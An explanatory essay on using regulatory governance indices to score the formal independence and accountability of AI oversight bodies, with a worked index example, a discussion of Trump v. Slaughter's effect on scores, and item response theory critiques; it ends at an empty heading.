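# Measuring the independence and accountability of AI oversight bodies with regulatory governance indices

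## What independence and accountability mean for a body that oversees AI

A regulatory governance index turns the legal design of a public regulator into a number. One index might score how well the law shields a regulator from ministers, and another might score how much the regulator has to explain about its own conduct. Economists built the first indices around 1990 to compare central banks. Political scientists then extended the method to regulators of electricity, telecoms, financial markets, food and medicines. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, now collects its own scores by questionnaire. People could apply the same method to the new public bodies that oversee AI, but the scores are easy to misread without a careful definition of "independent" and "accountable".

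An AI oversight body is a public body that tests, supervises or regulates AI systems or their makers, with or without legal powers. The best known are the AI safety institutes, which are technical units, usually inside a ministry or one of its agencies, that evaluate advanced AI models. The UK and the US announced theirs in November 2023, and the UK has since renamed its own the AI Security Institute. The think tank IAPS lists the lack of regulatory powers among the institutes' defining features in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*. The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has enforcement powers and uses them to apply the EU's AI Act to the makers of general-purpose models. National authorities in the member states enforce most of the rest of the Act. Existing regulators for data protection, competition or finance also apply their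 existing powers to companies that build or use AI.

### Why governments delegate

In this literature, delegation is a formal legal decision that moves authority over policy from elected politicians and their departments to a body that voters do not elect and ministers do not run. Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, list four reasons for it. A government may want to make its promises credible, gain expertise it lacks, leave the detail of rule-making to others, or shift the blame for an unpopular decision. Credibility and expertise are the most important of these reasons for AI oversight.

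The argument about promises, known as credible commitment, comes from monetary economics. A government that announces a policy may later have reason to change it, because circumstances have shifted or an election has put a different party in charge. Investors expect this, so they discount the promise from the start, and the policy fails even if every later change would have been well meant. *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) describes the standard case, in which a state has just opened its electricity or telecoms market. The state needs private money, but investors fear that it will go on favouring the old state monopoly. Since no legislature can bind the next one, an agency that ministers cannot easily steer is a partial substitute for a binding promise.

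Gilardi tested the argument on 33 regulators in seven West European countries, giving a score of zero where a ministry still did the regulating itself. Regulators of economic sectors were clearly more independent than those for food safety and medicines. Scores were also lower in countries with more veto players, the actors who must consent to a change of policy. That fits the theory reasonably well, since a country with many veto players can make stable promises without an agency. The type of sector and the number of veto players together accounted for about 40 percent of the variation. Exposure to the world economy, which the theory also predicted would matter, made no difference. Safety testing of AI looks more like regulating food and medicines than regulating electricity, so these results give little reason to expect AI bodies to score near the top of an independence scale.

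Governments also delegate for expertise, because ministers do not know how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Thatcher and Stone Sweet argue that delegating for credibility and delegating for expertise call for different designs. They describe an agency's "zone of discretion" as the powers it has received minus the instruments politicians keep for steering the agency or reversing its decisions. A government that delegates for credibility has to keep few of these instruments, or its promise will not be credible. A government that delegates for expertise can keep many, because ministers still get the experts' advice even when they overrule it.

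A safety institute inside a ministry may be exactly what a government that wanted technical advice would build, so it is not obviously a design failure. Trouble starts when people also expect it to convince the public that the government will not suppress an awkward test result. Such an institute may not even count as a delegated body in the sense used in this literature, since Thatcher and Stone Sweet exclude administrative offices of a larger bureaucracy.

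Governments also copy each other. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, report that a country was more likely to create an independent regulator when more of them already existed in other countries and sectors. They conclude that credibility is a better explanation for how much independence a regulator is given than for why it exists. Governments may be copying each other on safety institutes too, since IAPS counted five more jurisdictions that had followed the UK and the US.

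### The checker as a power

An agency strong enough to stand up to ministers and large companies is itself powerful, so someone has to check it. Critics of what they call "the rise of the unelected" raise this concern about central banks, courts and regulators. *Reversing delegation* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2022) accepts much of their criticism, agreeing that such bodies' decisions are not merely technical. An interest rate decision helps savers or borrowers, and a ruling that an AI model is too dangerous to release would settle how much risk the public should carry and for whose benefit. *Reversing delegation* also found that politicians who attacked these bodies seldom took powers back for long and often gave them more, so mistakes in the original design are likely to last.

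One defence of agencies is that they get better results than politicians would. This holds only if people agree on what the results should be, and Thatcher and Stone Sweet note that they often do not. A second, procedural defence is that agencies give reasons, publish information and consult more openly than a cabinet does. This is more promising, but it makes the case for an agency depend on what the agency has to disclose and to whom.

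Republican political philosophy (unrelated to the American party) has a more demanding version of the worry. Republicans hold that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard example of a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone but could interfere at any time. On this view, the slave is not free. Republicans call this condition domination, and it exists whether or not anyone uses the power.

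*Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power, and that the remedy includes ways for them to hold the powerful to account. An oversight body is an obvious way to do this, but it must also be accountable itself. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers the extreme case of government by a superintelligent AI, and argues that even a perfectly benevolent governor dominates citizens who cannot effectively contest what it does. The same reasoning applies to humans, so a panel of honest and brilliant evaluators would also dominate people if nobody could challenge its rulings. The paper also recalls the political scientist Robert Dahl's objection to "guardianship", or rule by those who know best: such rulers would need a degree of knowledge and virtue that is practically impossible to attain, and no identifiable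 group has shown that it has the competence.

Republican theorists accept that agencies need some discretion, because no rulebook covers every case. The Encyclopedia gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, whose discretion does not reduce anyone's freedom as long as it is held to a shared understanding of its goals and the means it may use. Philosophers disagree about whether effective rules that everyone knows are enough for this, as the procedural view holds, or whether the people concerned must also share in the control, as the democratic view holds. A tightly drafted AI statute could satisfy the procedural view but not the democratic one.

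In republican political theory, the usual remedy is contestation, which means that people affected by a decision can challenge it before someone who can change it. This works only if officials give reasons that outsiders can examine, everyone has equal access to the process, and an impartial forum hears the objection.

None of this rules out bodies that politicians do not run. *Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit, 2004) starts with the example of electoral boundaries. Members of parliament have a stake in where these fall, so many countries have a commission draw them. Parliament keeps what Pettit calls "hands-off control". It holds ultimate authority over the commission but does not direct its decisions, which the commission must justify by guidelines that all sides of politics have accepted. Pettit concedes that this is undemocratic if democracy means rule by the people's collective will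 through their representatives. Pettit prefers to define democracy as government guided by reasons the public can recognise in common debate, and by that standard an arm's-length body may do better than a parliament whose members have seats to protect. In *Dispersing Power within the State* (2024), Pettit extends the argument to central banks and statistics bureaus, as parts of a state in which no single part is sovereign.

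Guidelines are the weak point in AI oversight. Political parties can more or less agree on what a fair electoral boundary looks like. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, published in 2024 by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, describes where to set the thresholds for severe risk from advanced models as an open technical problem. It is also a political problem. An AI evaluator who lacks agreed guidelines has more room for personal judgement than an electoral commissioner, and therefore more decisions to account for.

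### Four things that "independent" can hide

People who call a regulator independent may mean that it is distant from politicians, that it is distant from companies, that it has broad powers, or that it answers to no one, and these qualities vary separately.

Most indices focus on independence from politicians. Gilardi and Maggetti give independence two components. A body must form its own view of what to do, and it must be able to act on that view without outside constraint. Formal independence is the insulation from politicians that laws and rules give a body, for example through a long fixed term for its head. De facto independence is how far the body decides in practice without interference from politicians or the companies it oversees. Formal and de facto independence can differ. According to Thatcher and Stone Sweet, Germany's competition authority, the Federal Cartel Office, became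 much more independent of politicians than its legal position warranted because strong informal norms of independence developed around it.

Legal insulation from ministers does little to keep companies at a distance. A regulator is captured when it has come to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Researchers look for signs such as staff moving between the agency and industry, frequent private contacts between the two, and a budget too small for the job. Independence from ministers can also conflict with independence from companies. In Gilardi's index, a regulator scores higher if its budget comes from outside the government, and fees from the regulated companies count as outside money. Such fees free a regulator from the finance ministry but may well make it more dependent on the industry.

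For safety institutes, independence from industry is a more pressing concern than independence from ministers. IAPS reports criticism that the institutes' relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. The Centre for Future Generations noted in 2024 that the UK's approach relied on voluntary commitments and on the institute's good working relations with AI companies. An institute that needs a company's permission to test has a reason to stay on friendly terms with that company, even if the law protects the institute well from ministerial interference.

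Scope of action is the range of powers and tasks a body has, from only publishing to making rules, inspecting and fining. It is separate from independence, since a ministry department can have sweeping powers but use them exactly as the minister directs, while a research institute that can only publish may be free to publish whatever its scientists find. The "zone of discretion" mixes the two because it subtracts controls from powers. That is sensible for measuring how far an agency can shift policy, but confusing for finding out whether a minister is pressuring it.

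The most useful definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a body of professional peers. Bovens adds interest groups and the wider public with some hesitation, because they often have no means to pass judgement or impose sanctions.

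This definition excludes much of what is usually called accountability. A safety institute that publishes its test results online is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular forum has to examine the results and question the people who produced them. Public consultation before a rule is made does not qualify either, because it does not let people judge what was done afterwards. Some consequence must also be possible, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information, but it can be informal. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still get redress by exposing a failure that parliament then presses the minister to fix.

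Accountability in this sense means answering for decisions after they are made. The kind of control that matters for an independent agency comes beforehand, as when a minister orders it to run a particular test or offers it money to drop one. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control, but he does not count orders, incentives and laws as accountability in themselves, because they do not oblige anyone to explain anything. The political scientist Arthur Lupia, whom Bovens cites, calls an agent accountable if the principal, the person or body that delegated the task, can control the agent.

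If accountability means control, then more independence means less accountability by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. Under Bovens's definition, an agency head whom no minister can instruct may still have to defend past decisions before a parliamentary committee and a court, so whether real agencies are both independent and accountable is an empirical question.

Contestation and accountability overlap, but one can exist without the other. A company that appeals against a fine contests a decision, and the court that hears the appeal is an accountability forum. But an agency might answer fully to parliament while a person harmed by one of its decisions has nowhere to complain.

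### From a legal provision to a number

A composite index is a single score, the weighted average of many items. Each item is a question, such as how long the agency head's term lasts. Coding means assigning a number to each possible answer. In Gilardi's index, which runs from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most), a term of more than eight years scores 1, six to eight years 0.8, five years 0.6 and four years 0.4. A shorter term, or one at the appointer's discretion, scores 0.2, and no fixed term scores 0. An AI authority whose head has a five-year term would therefore score 0.6 on this item.

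The agency head's term of office is one of six items that Gilardi averages into one dimension, and the index is the average of five dimensions. The term therefore has a weight of 1/6 × 1/5, or 1/30, in the index. A five-year term, which scores 0.6, contributes 0.6 × 1/30 = 0.02 to the final score. If parliament lengthened the term to nine years, the item would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the index would rise by 0.4 × 1/30, or about 0.013.

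The law sets the five-year term but not the score it receives. The coding treats an increase from four years to five as equal to an increase from five to eight, which no statute supports. Gilardi admits that any way of combining the dimensions is arbitrary and chooses equal weights because they are simplest. Someone who thought protection from dismissal mattered far more than term length could give it more weight, and might rank the same regulators differently. When Gilardi reran the analysis of the 33 regulators with different weights, the results were similar but not identical.

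## Scoring formal independence from the text of laws

The head's term of office is one of 21 items in Gilardi's index, and the others work in much the same way. Because the index measures formal independence, the coder who assigns the numbers reads the agency's statute and accompanying rules, and can ignore how the agency behaves.

Six items concern the agency's head, and six more repeat the same questions for the members of its management board. Four cover relations with government and parliament, four cover money and organisation, and one covers the agency's share of regulatory power. The table gives every answer and its score, and the last column scores an invented AI commission.

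| Group | Item | Answers and scores | AI commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head (6 items) and board (the same 6 again) | Term of office | over 8 years 1; 6 to 8 years 0.80; 5 years 0.60; 4 years 0.40; under 4 years or at the appointer's discretion 0.20; no fixed term 0 | 0.60 |
| | Who appoints | the board (for the head) or the head (for the board) 1; a mix of government and parliament 0.75; parliament 0.50; the government collectively 0.25; one or two ministers 0 | 0 |
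| | Dismissal | impossible 1; only for reasons unrelated to policy 0.67; no specific provision 0.33; at the appointer's discretion 0 | 0.67 |
| | Other government office | forbidden 1; only with the government's permission 0.50; allowed, or no provision 0 | 1 |
| | Renewal of the appointment | none 1; once 0.50; more than once 0 | 0.50 |
| | Independence a formal requirement for the post | yes 1; no 0 | 1 |
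| Relations with government and parliament | Law states the agency's independence | yes 1; no 0 | 1 |
| | Obligations to the government | none 1; annual report for information 0.67; annual report needing approval 0.33; full accountability 0 | 0.67 |
| | Obligations to parliament | same answers and scores | 0.67 |
| | Who, other than a court, can overturn its decisions | nobody 1; a specialist body 0.67; the government, but only under certain conditions 0.33; the government, whenever it likes 0 | 1 |
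| Finance and organisation | Source of the budget | fees from the industry 1; fees and state money 0.50; state money 0 | 0 |
| | Control of the budget | the agency 1; the audit office or a court 0.67; agency and government together 0.33; the government 0 | 0.67 |
| | Internal organisation | the agency decides 1; agency and government together 0.50; the government 0 | 1 |
| | Staff policy | same answers and scores | 1 |
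| Competence | Who regulates the sector | the agency alone 1; with another independent authority 0.75; with parliament 0.50; with the government 0.25; the agency only advises 0 | 0.25 |

In this example, one minister appoints the commission's head and board to five-year terms, renewable once, and can dismiss them only for reasons unrelated to policy. They cannot hold any other government office, and the law requires them to be independent. The commission sends annual reports to the government and parliament for information, and only a court can overturn its decisions. The state funds the commission and the national audit office controls its budget, but it decides its own internal organisation and hires its own staff. It shares responsibility for regulating AI with the government.

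The coder first averages the items within each group:

- Head: (0.60 + 0 + 0.67 + 1 + 0.50 + 1) ÷ 6 = 0.628
- Board: the same six scores, so 0.628
- Relations: (1 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.835
- Finance and organisation: (0 + 0.67 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.668
- Competence: 0.25

The index is the average of the five group scores: (0.628 + 0.628 + 0.835 + 0.668 + 0.25) ÷ 5 = 0.602.

Competence has only one item, so that item makes up a fifth of the index. If parliament gave the commission sole charge of AI regulation, its index score would rise from 0.60 to 0.75, although the minister's control over the people running it would not change. *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* notes that this part of Gilardi's index rests on the assumption that an agency with more power is also more independent. Replacing the commission's state funding with fees from AI companies would add another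 0.05.

### The central bank index behind it

*The Same, But Different* (Gilardi, 2007) traces the index to an earlier one for central banks. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored central bank charters in 72 countries for each decade from the 1950s to the 1980s. It scored 16 items from 0 to 1 and combined them in two steps, as Gilardi later did. Its index is still the usual one for central banks, according to *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (Adrian, Khan and Menand, 2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper.

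The two indices differ in purpose. Cukierman and colleagues wanted to know which central banks could hold down inflation, so they gave higher scores to features they expected to help. Limits on lending to the government make up half of the index, because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank will be tempted to print money. Another 15 percent depends on how prominent price stability is among the bank's legal objectives, though Cukierman and colleagues acknowledge that this item does not reflect a bank's general independence from government. The remaining 35 percent covers the governor's position (20 percent) and who decides monetary policy (15 percent).

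Regulators of telecoms, medicines and food have no common goal like low inflation, so Gilardi dropped the items on lending and objectives. He kept four questions about the central bank governor almost word for word, covering term of office, appointment, dismissal and other government posts. To these he added whether the appointment is renewable and whether the appointee must be independent. He repeated all six questions for the board and weighted the index's five groups of questions equally.

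The scores for the retained questions also changed, most of all for dismissal. Cukierman and colleagues give a central bank the full score of 1 if its charter has no provision for dismissing the governor, while Gilardi gives a regulator 0.33 if its law has no specific provision on dismissal. An AI statute that did not mention dismissal would therefore get the best possible score on the central bank scale and the second worst on the regulator scale.

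Neither score for a silent statute is right everywhere, because the effect of silence depends on a country's general law. In the US, the power to appoint an official normally includes the power to remove that official unless the statute specifies otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) traces this principle to the early nineteenth century. Silence in a US statute should therefore probably be coded as dismissal at the appointer's discretion, which scores 0. Coders may need to look beyond an agency's own statute to determine whether a minister can fire its head.

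### What the index found in Europe

Of the first 33 regulators Gilardi scored, the Belgian and Italian energy regulators scored highest, at 0.75, just ahead of the British telecoms regulator at 0.74. Germany's medicines institute had the lowest score of any separate agency, 0.21. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) extended the scoring to 106 regulators in 17 West European countries, covering telecoms, electricity, financial markets, competition, medicines, food safety and the environment. Gilardi collected the answers by questionnaire from agency officials, because the legal documents were hard to identify and obtain and language was a barrier. The questions covered only formal procedures written in statutes.

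The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. The average understates how independent the agencies were, because 23 of the 106 cases were ministries, which score zero. Without them, Gilardi's figures imply an average of about 0.52 for the remaining 83 agencies, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The invented AI commission, at 0.60, would be somewhat more independent than the typical agency.

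As in the smaller sample, economic regulators were more independent than social regulators, the literature's term for those covering health, safety and the environment. Utility regulators (telecoms and electricity) scored about twice as high as social regulators, and the gap was 0.32 when Gilardi allowed for differences in national politics. Regulators of financial markets and competition fell in between, 0.22 above the social regulators.

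Gilardi again explains the gap by credibility, which matters most to investors who cannot pull out, such as a company that has built a power grid. Credibility matters less for food safety rules, which exist mainly to protect consumers. Gilardi concedes that it cannot explain some exceptions, such as the Swedish medicines regulator, which scored 0.69, and the Spanish electricity regulator, which scored only 0.44. One possible reason is that ministers like to have someone else to blame when a medicine turns out to be dangerous.

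AI safety is also social regulation, so the larger sample supports the earlier expectation that AI safety bodies will get relatively little independence. AI developers invest heavily in data centres and may well want protection from sudden rule changes. That would be a stronger reason to insulate the body that controls their access to the market than to insulate one that looks for dangerous capabilities in their models.

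The predicted score is higher for a country that has already decided to create a separate agency. Much of the gap between economic and social regulation could come from the ministries that scored zero. Gilardi also ran a model that separates the decision to create an agency from the decision about how independent to make it. In that model, the only clear difference among existing agencies was between utility regulators and all others. The estimates imply a score of about 0.63 for a utility regulator and 0.50 for any other. Gilardi warns that this model is unreliable because nearly the same variables have to explain both decisions. If it is roughly right, the big question for AI safety is whether there is an agency at all, and we could expect a middling score for any agency that does exist.

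Domestic politics also mattered. A government that expects to lose office may create an independent agency to stop its successors from undoing its policies. The agency would also constrain the government that created it, so this makes most sense for a party that does not expect to return soon. Gilardi tested the idea with a measure of "replacement risk", which combines how quickly governments fall with how much their party make-up changes. Independence rose with this risk and then fell, with a turning point, calculated from the coefficients, of about 0.39, between the averages for Norway (0.25) and France (0.57).

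This suggests a second route to an independent AI body, one that does not depend on investors. If the parties disagree strongly about AI safety, a government that cares about it and expects a long spell in opposition has a reason to put its safety body beyond the next minister's control. It has less reason to do so if it expects to alternate in power with its rivals every few years. The evidence is fairly rough, since Gilardi had to use each country's average risk from 1960 to 2000 instead of the risk when a government created its agency.

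Conclusions about central banks may also not hold for regulators, even though the two indices are related. Gilardi compared the two types of institution in the same 17 countries and found that regulators were less independent in countries with many veto players, while central banks were more independent there, at least until European treaty rules took over. The usual theory of credible commitment applies equally to both, so it cannot explain the difference. Gilardi concluded that existing explanations were missing something important.

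### Laws that change and laws that people ignore

A score describes the law on a particular date, so Cukierman and colleagues gave each central bank a separate score for each decade. When a law changed partway through, they used whichever version had been in force for at least half of the period. Many scores stayed the same for decades because central bank laws change slowly.

Scores can also change quickly. The Maastricht Treaty, which set the conditions for joining the euro, required countries to strengthen the independence of their central banks. Scores rose and converged, and their link with veto players disappeared. Someone who had only the later scores would have concluded that national politics had nothing to do with central bank independence. Gilardi had scores for regulators from only one point in time, since nobody had yet collected them over time. AI laws are new and legislators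 are still amending them, so a score for an AI body needs a date and will probably be outdated soon.

Cukierman and colleagues, who made the central bank index, knew that even an up-to-date score can be a poor guide to practice. In Argentina, the law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Governors lasted about a year on average between 1950 and 1989, yet Argentina's legal score for the 1980s was 0.40, above the median. Across all countries, longer legal terms were associated with less frequent changes of governor, but the relationship was weak. The length of the term and the decade together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in turnover.

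Coroado and Magalhães (2022), in *Rules or legacies*, studied how people moved between Portuguese regulators, companies and politics, and found that differences in formal independence had mattered little. A disproportionate share of financial regulators came from the industry and went back to it. Appointments of people with political links seemed to depend more on whether the state had historically controlled the sector than on formal independence.

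Gilardi would reply that these cases do not count against the index, because it is meant to measure only what is in the statutes. That is a fair defence against the Argentine example, where custom overrode a protection granted by law. It is weaker when the law itself removes the protection but the statute's wording stays the same.

### What Trump v. Slaughter does to the score

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law. Five commissioners run it for seven-year terms. Under its statute, the president may remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". These grounds do not include disagreement about policy, so a coder using Gilardi's index would score the dismissal item 0.67.

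Soon after returning to office in January 2025, President Trump fired the commission's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any of the three faults, and told them their continued service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that upheld the same protection for the same agency.

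The Supreme Court reversed this in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so officials who exercise it must be removable at will. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court, which the majority regarded as plainly executive work. The Court held the removal protection unconstitutional and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

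A protection stays in the text of a statute after a court strikes it down. A coder who read only the FTC's statute would therefore still enter 0.67, but the correct answer is now "at the appointer's discretion", which scores 0. Unlike the error in the Argentine case, this one is an error in measuring formal independence itself, because the constitution is part of the law that governs the agency.

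The same words can now deserve different scores at different agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, dozens of agencies have removal clauses similar or identical to the FTC's, and most of these now look legally precarious. The Federal Reserve also has such a clause, but in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as the FTC case, the Court upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of what it called the bank's distinct historical tradition. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that the Court found the administration had not given the governor it fired a chance to argue her case. Because of these two opinions, a coder would have to enter 0 for the FTC and 0.67 for the Federal Reserve.

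Suppose a court did the same to the invented AI commission, so that the minister could dismiss its head and board at any time for any reason. The dismissal items for the head and the board would each fall from 0.67 to 0. Each item has a weight of 1/30, so the index would fall by 2 × 0.67 ÷ 30, or about 0.045, from 0.60 to 0.56. This drop is about a third of the standard deviation among Gilardi's 83 agencies.

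A stricter coder might also lower the term-of-office score from 0.60 to 0.20 for both the head and the board, because a five-year term that the minister can end at any time is in effect a term at the appointer's discretion. The index would then fall to 0.53. The coding rules do not specify which reading is correct.

Either way, the drop seems far too small. A head who can be fired for an unwelcome decision has lost much of the benefit of a fixed term and a ban on other posts, yet both still add to the score. If parliament also switched the commission from state money to industry fees, the resulting gain of 0.05 would slightly more than offset the loss of 0.045, and the commission would appear as independent as before.

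Adrian and colleagues criticise the central bank index for the same "partial credit". In their example, a governor whom the government can dismiss at any time for no reason still earns 0.15 of the 0.20 points available for the governor's position. They propose an all-or-nothing item instead. A governor counts as independent only with a term longer than the electoral cycle, an appointment that involves someone outside the executive, protection from dismissal over policy, a salary, and no other senior government job. A governor who fails any condition scores 0.

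Under that rule, a decision like *Slaughter* would lower an official's score from 1 to 0 if the official had met every condition, which is closer to what happened at the FTC. But the head of the invented commission would have scored 0 even before losing the protection, because a minister alone makes the appointment. A head whom the minister can also fire at will would get the same score. Many AI bodies may fail at least one condition, so it might be more useful to report the dismissal rule separately than to include it in either kind of average.

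The ruling may also force American legislators to choose between giving an AI body strong powers and giving its leaders secure jobs. Writing rules for private companies, deciding cases against them and taking them to court all count as executive power, so the president could almost certainly remove the leaders of an AI agency with these powers at will. A body that only tested models and published the results might still be able to protect its leaders, since the Court did not define the outer limits of executive power. Gilardi's index counts both regulatory powers and protection from dismissal as independence, so a gain on the competence item could conceal the loss on dismissal.

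Congress has other ways to keep some distance between an agency and the president. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present before an agency can act, or a supermajority that would need at least one vote from the party out of power. Such rules could also slow an agency down or stop it from acting at all. None of Gilardi's 21 items covers quorums or voting rules, so an agency's score would not change if it regained some independence this way.

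## Testing whether the items measure one thing

An average is meaningful only if its parts measure the same thing. Gilardi's index treats 21 very different items as signs of a single quality. In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* (2012), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop tested whether the items measure one thing and found that four do not, including the question of who appoints the people in charge.

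### Five faults in the older indices

Hanretty and Koop's first complaint is that several indices count a regulator's powers as part of its independence. Edwards and Waverman's index of telecoms regulators gave higher scores to regulators with more power over interconnection, the terms on which phone companies connect to each other's networks. If interconnection charges turned out to be lower under high-scoring regulators, nobody could tell whether this was because politicians had not interfered or because the regulators had the power to cut charges.

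Laws that leave something unstated are also hard to score. Gilardi gives a 0 both to a law that allows the agency's head to hold another government office and to a law that does not mention the matter. But legislators who respect a regulator's independence may leave out a ban because they never imagine the head taking a second post. Other indices treat an unstated term of office as an arbitrarily short one. Such scoring assumes that every gap in a statute favours the government, and Hanretty and Koop knew of nobody who had argued for that assumption.

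The ranking of an item's possible answers can also be wrong. Most indices score appointment by parliament as more independent than appointment by the government, but a cabinet with a parliamentary majority can often get its candidate through either way. Some parliaments use a voting system that lets each party pick its own board members, which could produce a more partisan board than a minister would have chosen.

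The weights in these indices are mostly arbitrary. Cukierman and colleagues chose the weights that seemed most plausible to them. Gilardi gives each group of items equal weight, but the groups differ in size, so the single item on competence counts six times as much as the item on dismissing the agency's head.

Indices usually space the scores for an item's answers evenly, as Gilardi does for reappointment. Renewal threatens independence because an agency head who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. After two terms, many heads would rather retire or move on, so allowing a third may do little extra harm. Allowing several renewals instead of one should then lower the score by less than allowing one instead of none.

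### An agency as a test-taker

Hanretty and Koop's remedy is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. An examiner can see a pupil's answers but not the pupil's mathematical ability. If pupils who do well on the rest of the test usually get question 7 right and the others usually get it wrong, question 7 is a good guide to ability. If both groups do equally well on it, it probably measures something else.

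In this application, the agency is the test-taker, each legal provision is a question, and formal independence is the ability that the researchers want to estimate. Independence is a latent trait, a quality that nobody can observe directly but that leaves a pattern in the answers to several items. The model is:

x*ᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

- i stands for an agency and j for an item, so x*ᵢⱼ concerns one agency's answer to one item.
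- θᵢ (theta) is the agency's formal independence, on a scale where the average agency is at about 0.
- βⱼ (beta) is the item's discrimination parameter, which measures how strongly the answer depends on independence.
- αⱼ (alpha) is a constant for the item. It is high if even agencies with little independence tend to have the provision.
- εᵢⱼ (epsilon) is random error, which covers everything else that shaped this part of the agency's law.
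- x*ᵢⱼ is the agency's unobserved position on the item. A statute contains only an answer such as "five years", so the model also estimates cut-off points that divide the possible positions into answers.

The discrimination parameter, β, matters most for this test. The table uses invented values of β to show how likely two agencies are to have a provision. It assumes a yes-or-no item with a constant of 0, a cut-off at 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 1.

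| Discrimination (β) | Less independent agency (θ = −1) | More independent agency (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 93% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 84% | 16% |

With a β of 1.5, the provision is a good sign of independence. With a β of 0, it is equally likely in both agencies, so it doesn't help show which is more independent. A β below 0 means that the supposedly independent answer is more common among agencies that look less independent on the other items. In that case, either the answers are in the wrong order or the item measures something else.

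The model deals with most of the five faults. It replaces chosen weights with discrimination parameters and does not require evenly spaced cut-offs. Hanretty and Koop also recorded silence as a separate answer, so they could test whether it is associated with low independence.

### What 175 regulators showed

Hanretty and Koop identified 502 organisations from the membership lists of international bodies in seven sectors: competition, financial markets, telecoms, energy, medicines, food safety and the environment. They sent each one an online questionnaire about the provisions in Gilardi's index and got 175 usable responses. They presented it as a survey about governance so that officials would not be tempted to exaggerate their independence, although a few questions had to mention independence.

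To check the answers, the researchers read the statutes of the 20 European competition authorities that had responded. Agreement between the two sources was 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of the disagreement arose because officials knew whether nominations for a post were binding, while the researchers often could not tell from the statute.

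This is good evidence that competition officials know their own laws, but it covers only one sector. The sample also includes relatively few of the regulators that AI safety bodies most resemble. *Comparing regulatory agencies* (Hanretty and Koop, 2009), a report on the same survey, counts 54 competition authorities but only 13 medicines regulators, seven food safety regulators and seven environmental ones. Agencies in richer countries were more likely to respond.

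Four items had discrimination parameters that were negative or close to zero:

- who appoints the agency's head
- who appoints the board
- whether the agency has exclusive competence in its sector
- what the agency must report to the legislature

Agencies with appointments made by the executive tended to score as more independent on the other items. So did agencies with heavier reporting duties to the legislature, which matters for the relationship between independence and accountability. Exclusive competence was almost unrelated to independence. Hanretty and Koop removed the four items behind these results and estimated the model again.

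The term of office of board members was the most informative item, because it had a large discrimination parameter and its answers separated agencies across a wide range of independence. Items on the agency head and board should generally have had more weight than Gilardi gave them, and items on the running of the organisation should have had less.

Missing rules on terms of office were associated with low independence, as assumed in the older indices, but missing rules on dismissal were not. An agency with no dismissal rule could be more independent than one with an explicit but weak rule. Such gaps are common. In the survey, 13 percent of agencies had no specific rule on dismissing the head, and 18 percent of those with a board had none on dismissing its members.

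Hanretty and Koop rank provisions by how hard it would be for a reluctant politician to concede them, but this part of their analysis looks wrong. They put full control over internal organisation among the hardest, yet 68 percent of agencies had it, according to their survey report. They also estimate that an agency needs a θ of about 1, well above average, to have an even chance of a formal statement of independence, although 81 percent of agencies had one.

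In the equation, an agency has an even chance of having a provision where αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ = 0. If βⱼ is positive, a provision that most agencies have reaches that point at a below-average θ. Hanretty and Koop may have read the constant αⱼ as the threshold, which would reverse its sign. The discrimination parameters do not depend on this reading, so the result for the four items stands. The finding about silence depends on comparing thresholds, so it is less secure.

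### A conclusion that changed

Gilardi found that independence rose with replacement risk and then fell. Hanretty and Koop applied their model to the data on the same 106 regulators, and the fall disappeared under the revised measure. When they left out the squared term that had produced the fall, independence simply rose with replacement risk.

Moving from Norway's average risk (0.25) to France's (0.57) lowers the predicted score by only about 0.02 with the original measure, but raises it by about 0.17 with the revised measure.

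Gilardi had already reported that the original result became unstable with two of the three available measures of veto players. There is now less reason to think that parties expecting to alternate in office would hesitate to put an AI safety body beyond a minister's control. Gilardi's other conclusions still held. Economic regulators were more independent than social ones by similar margins, and countries with more veto players had less independent regulators.

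### Does it matter who appoints?

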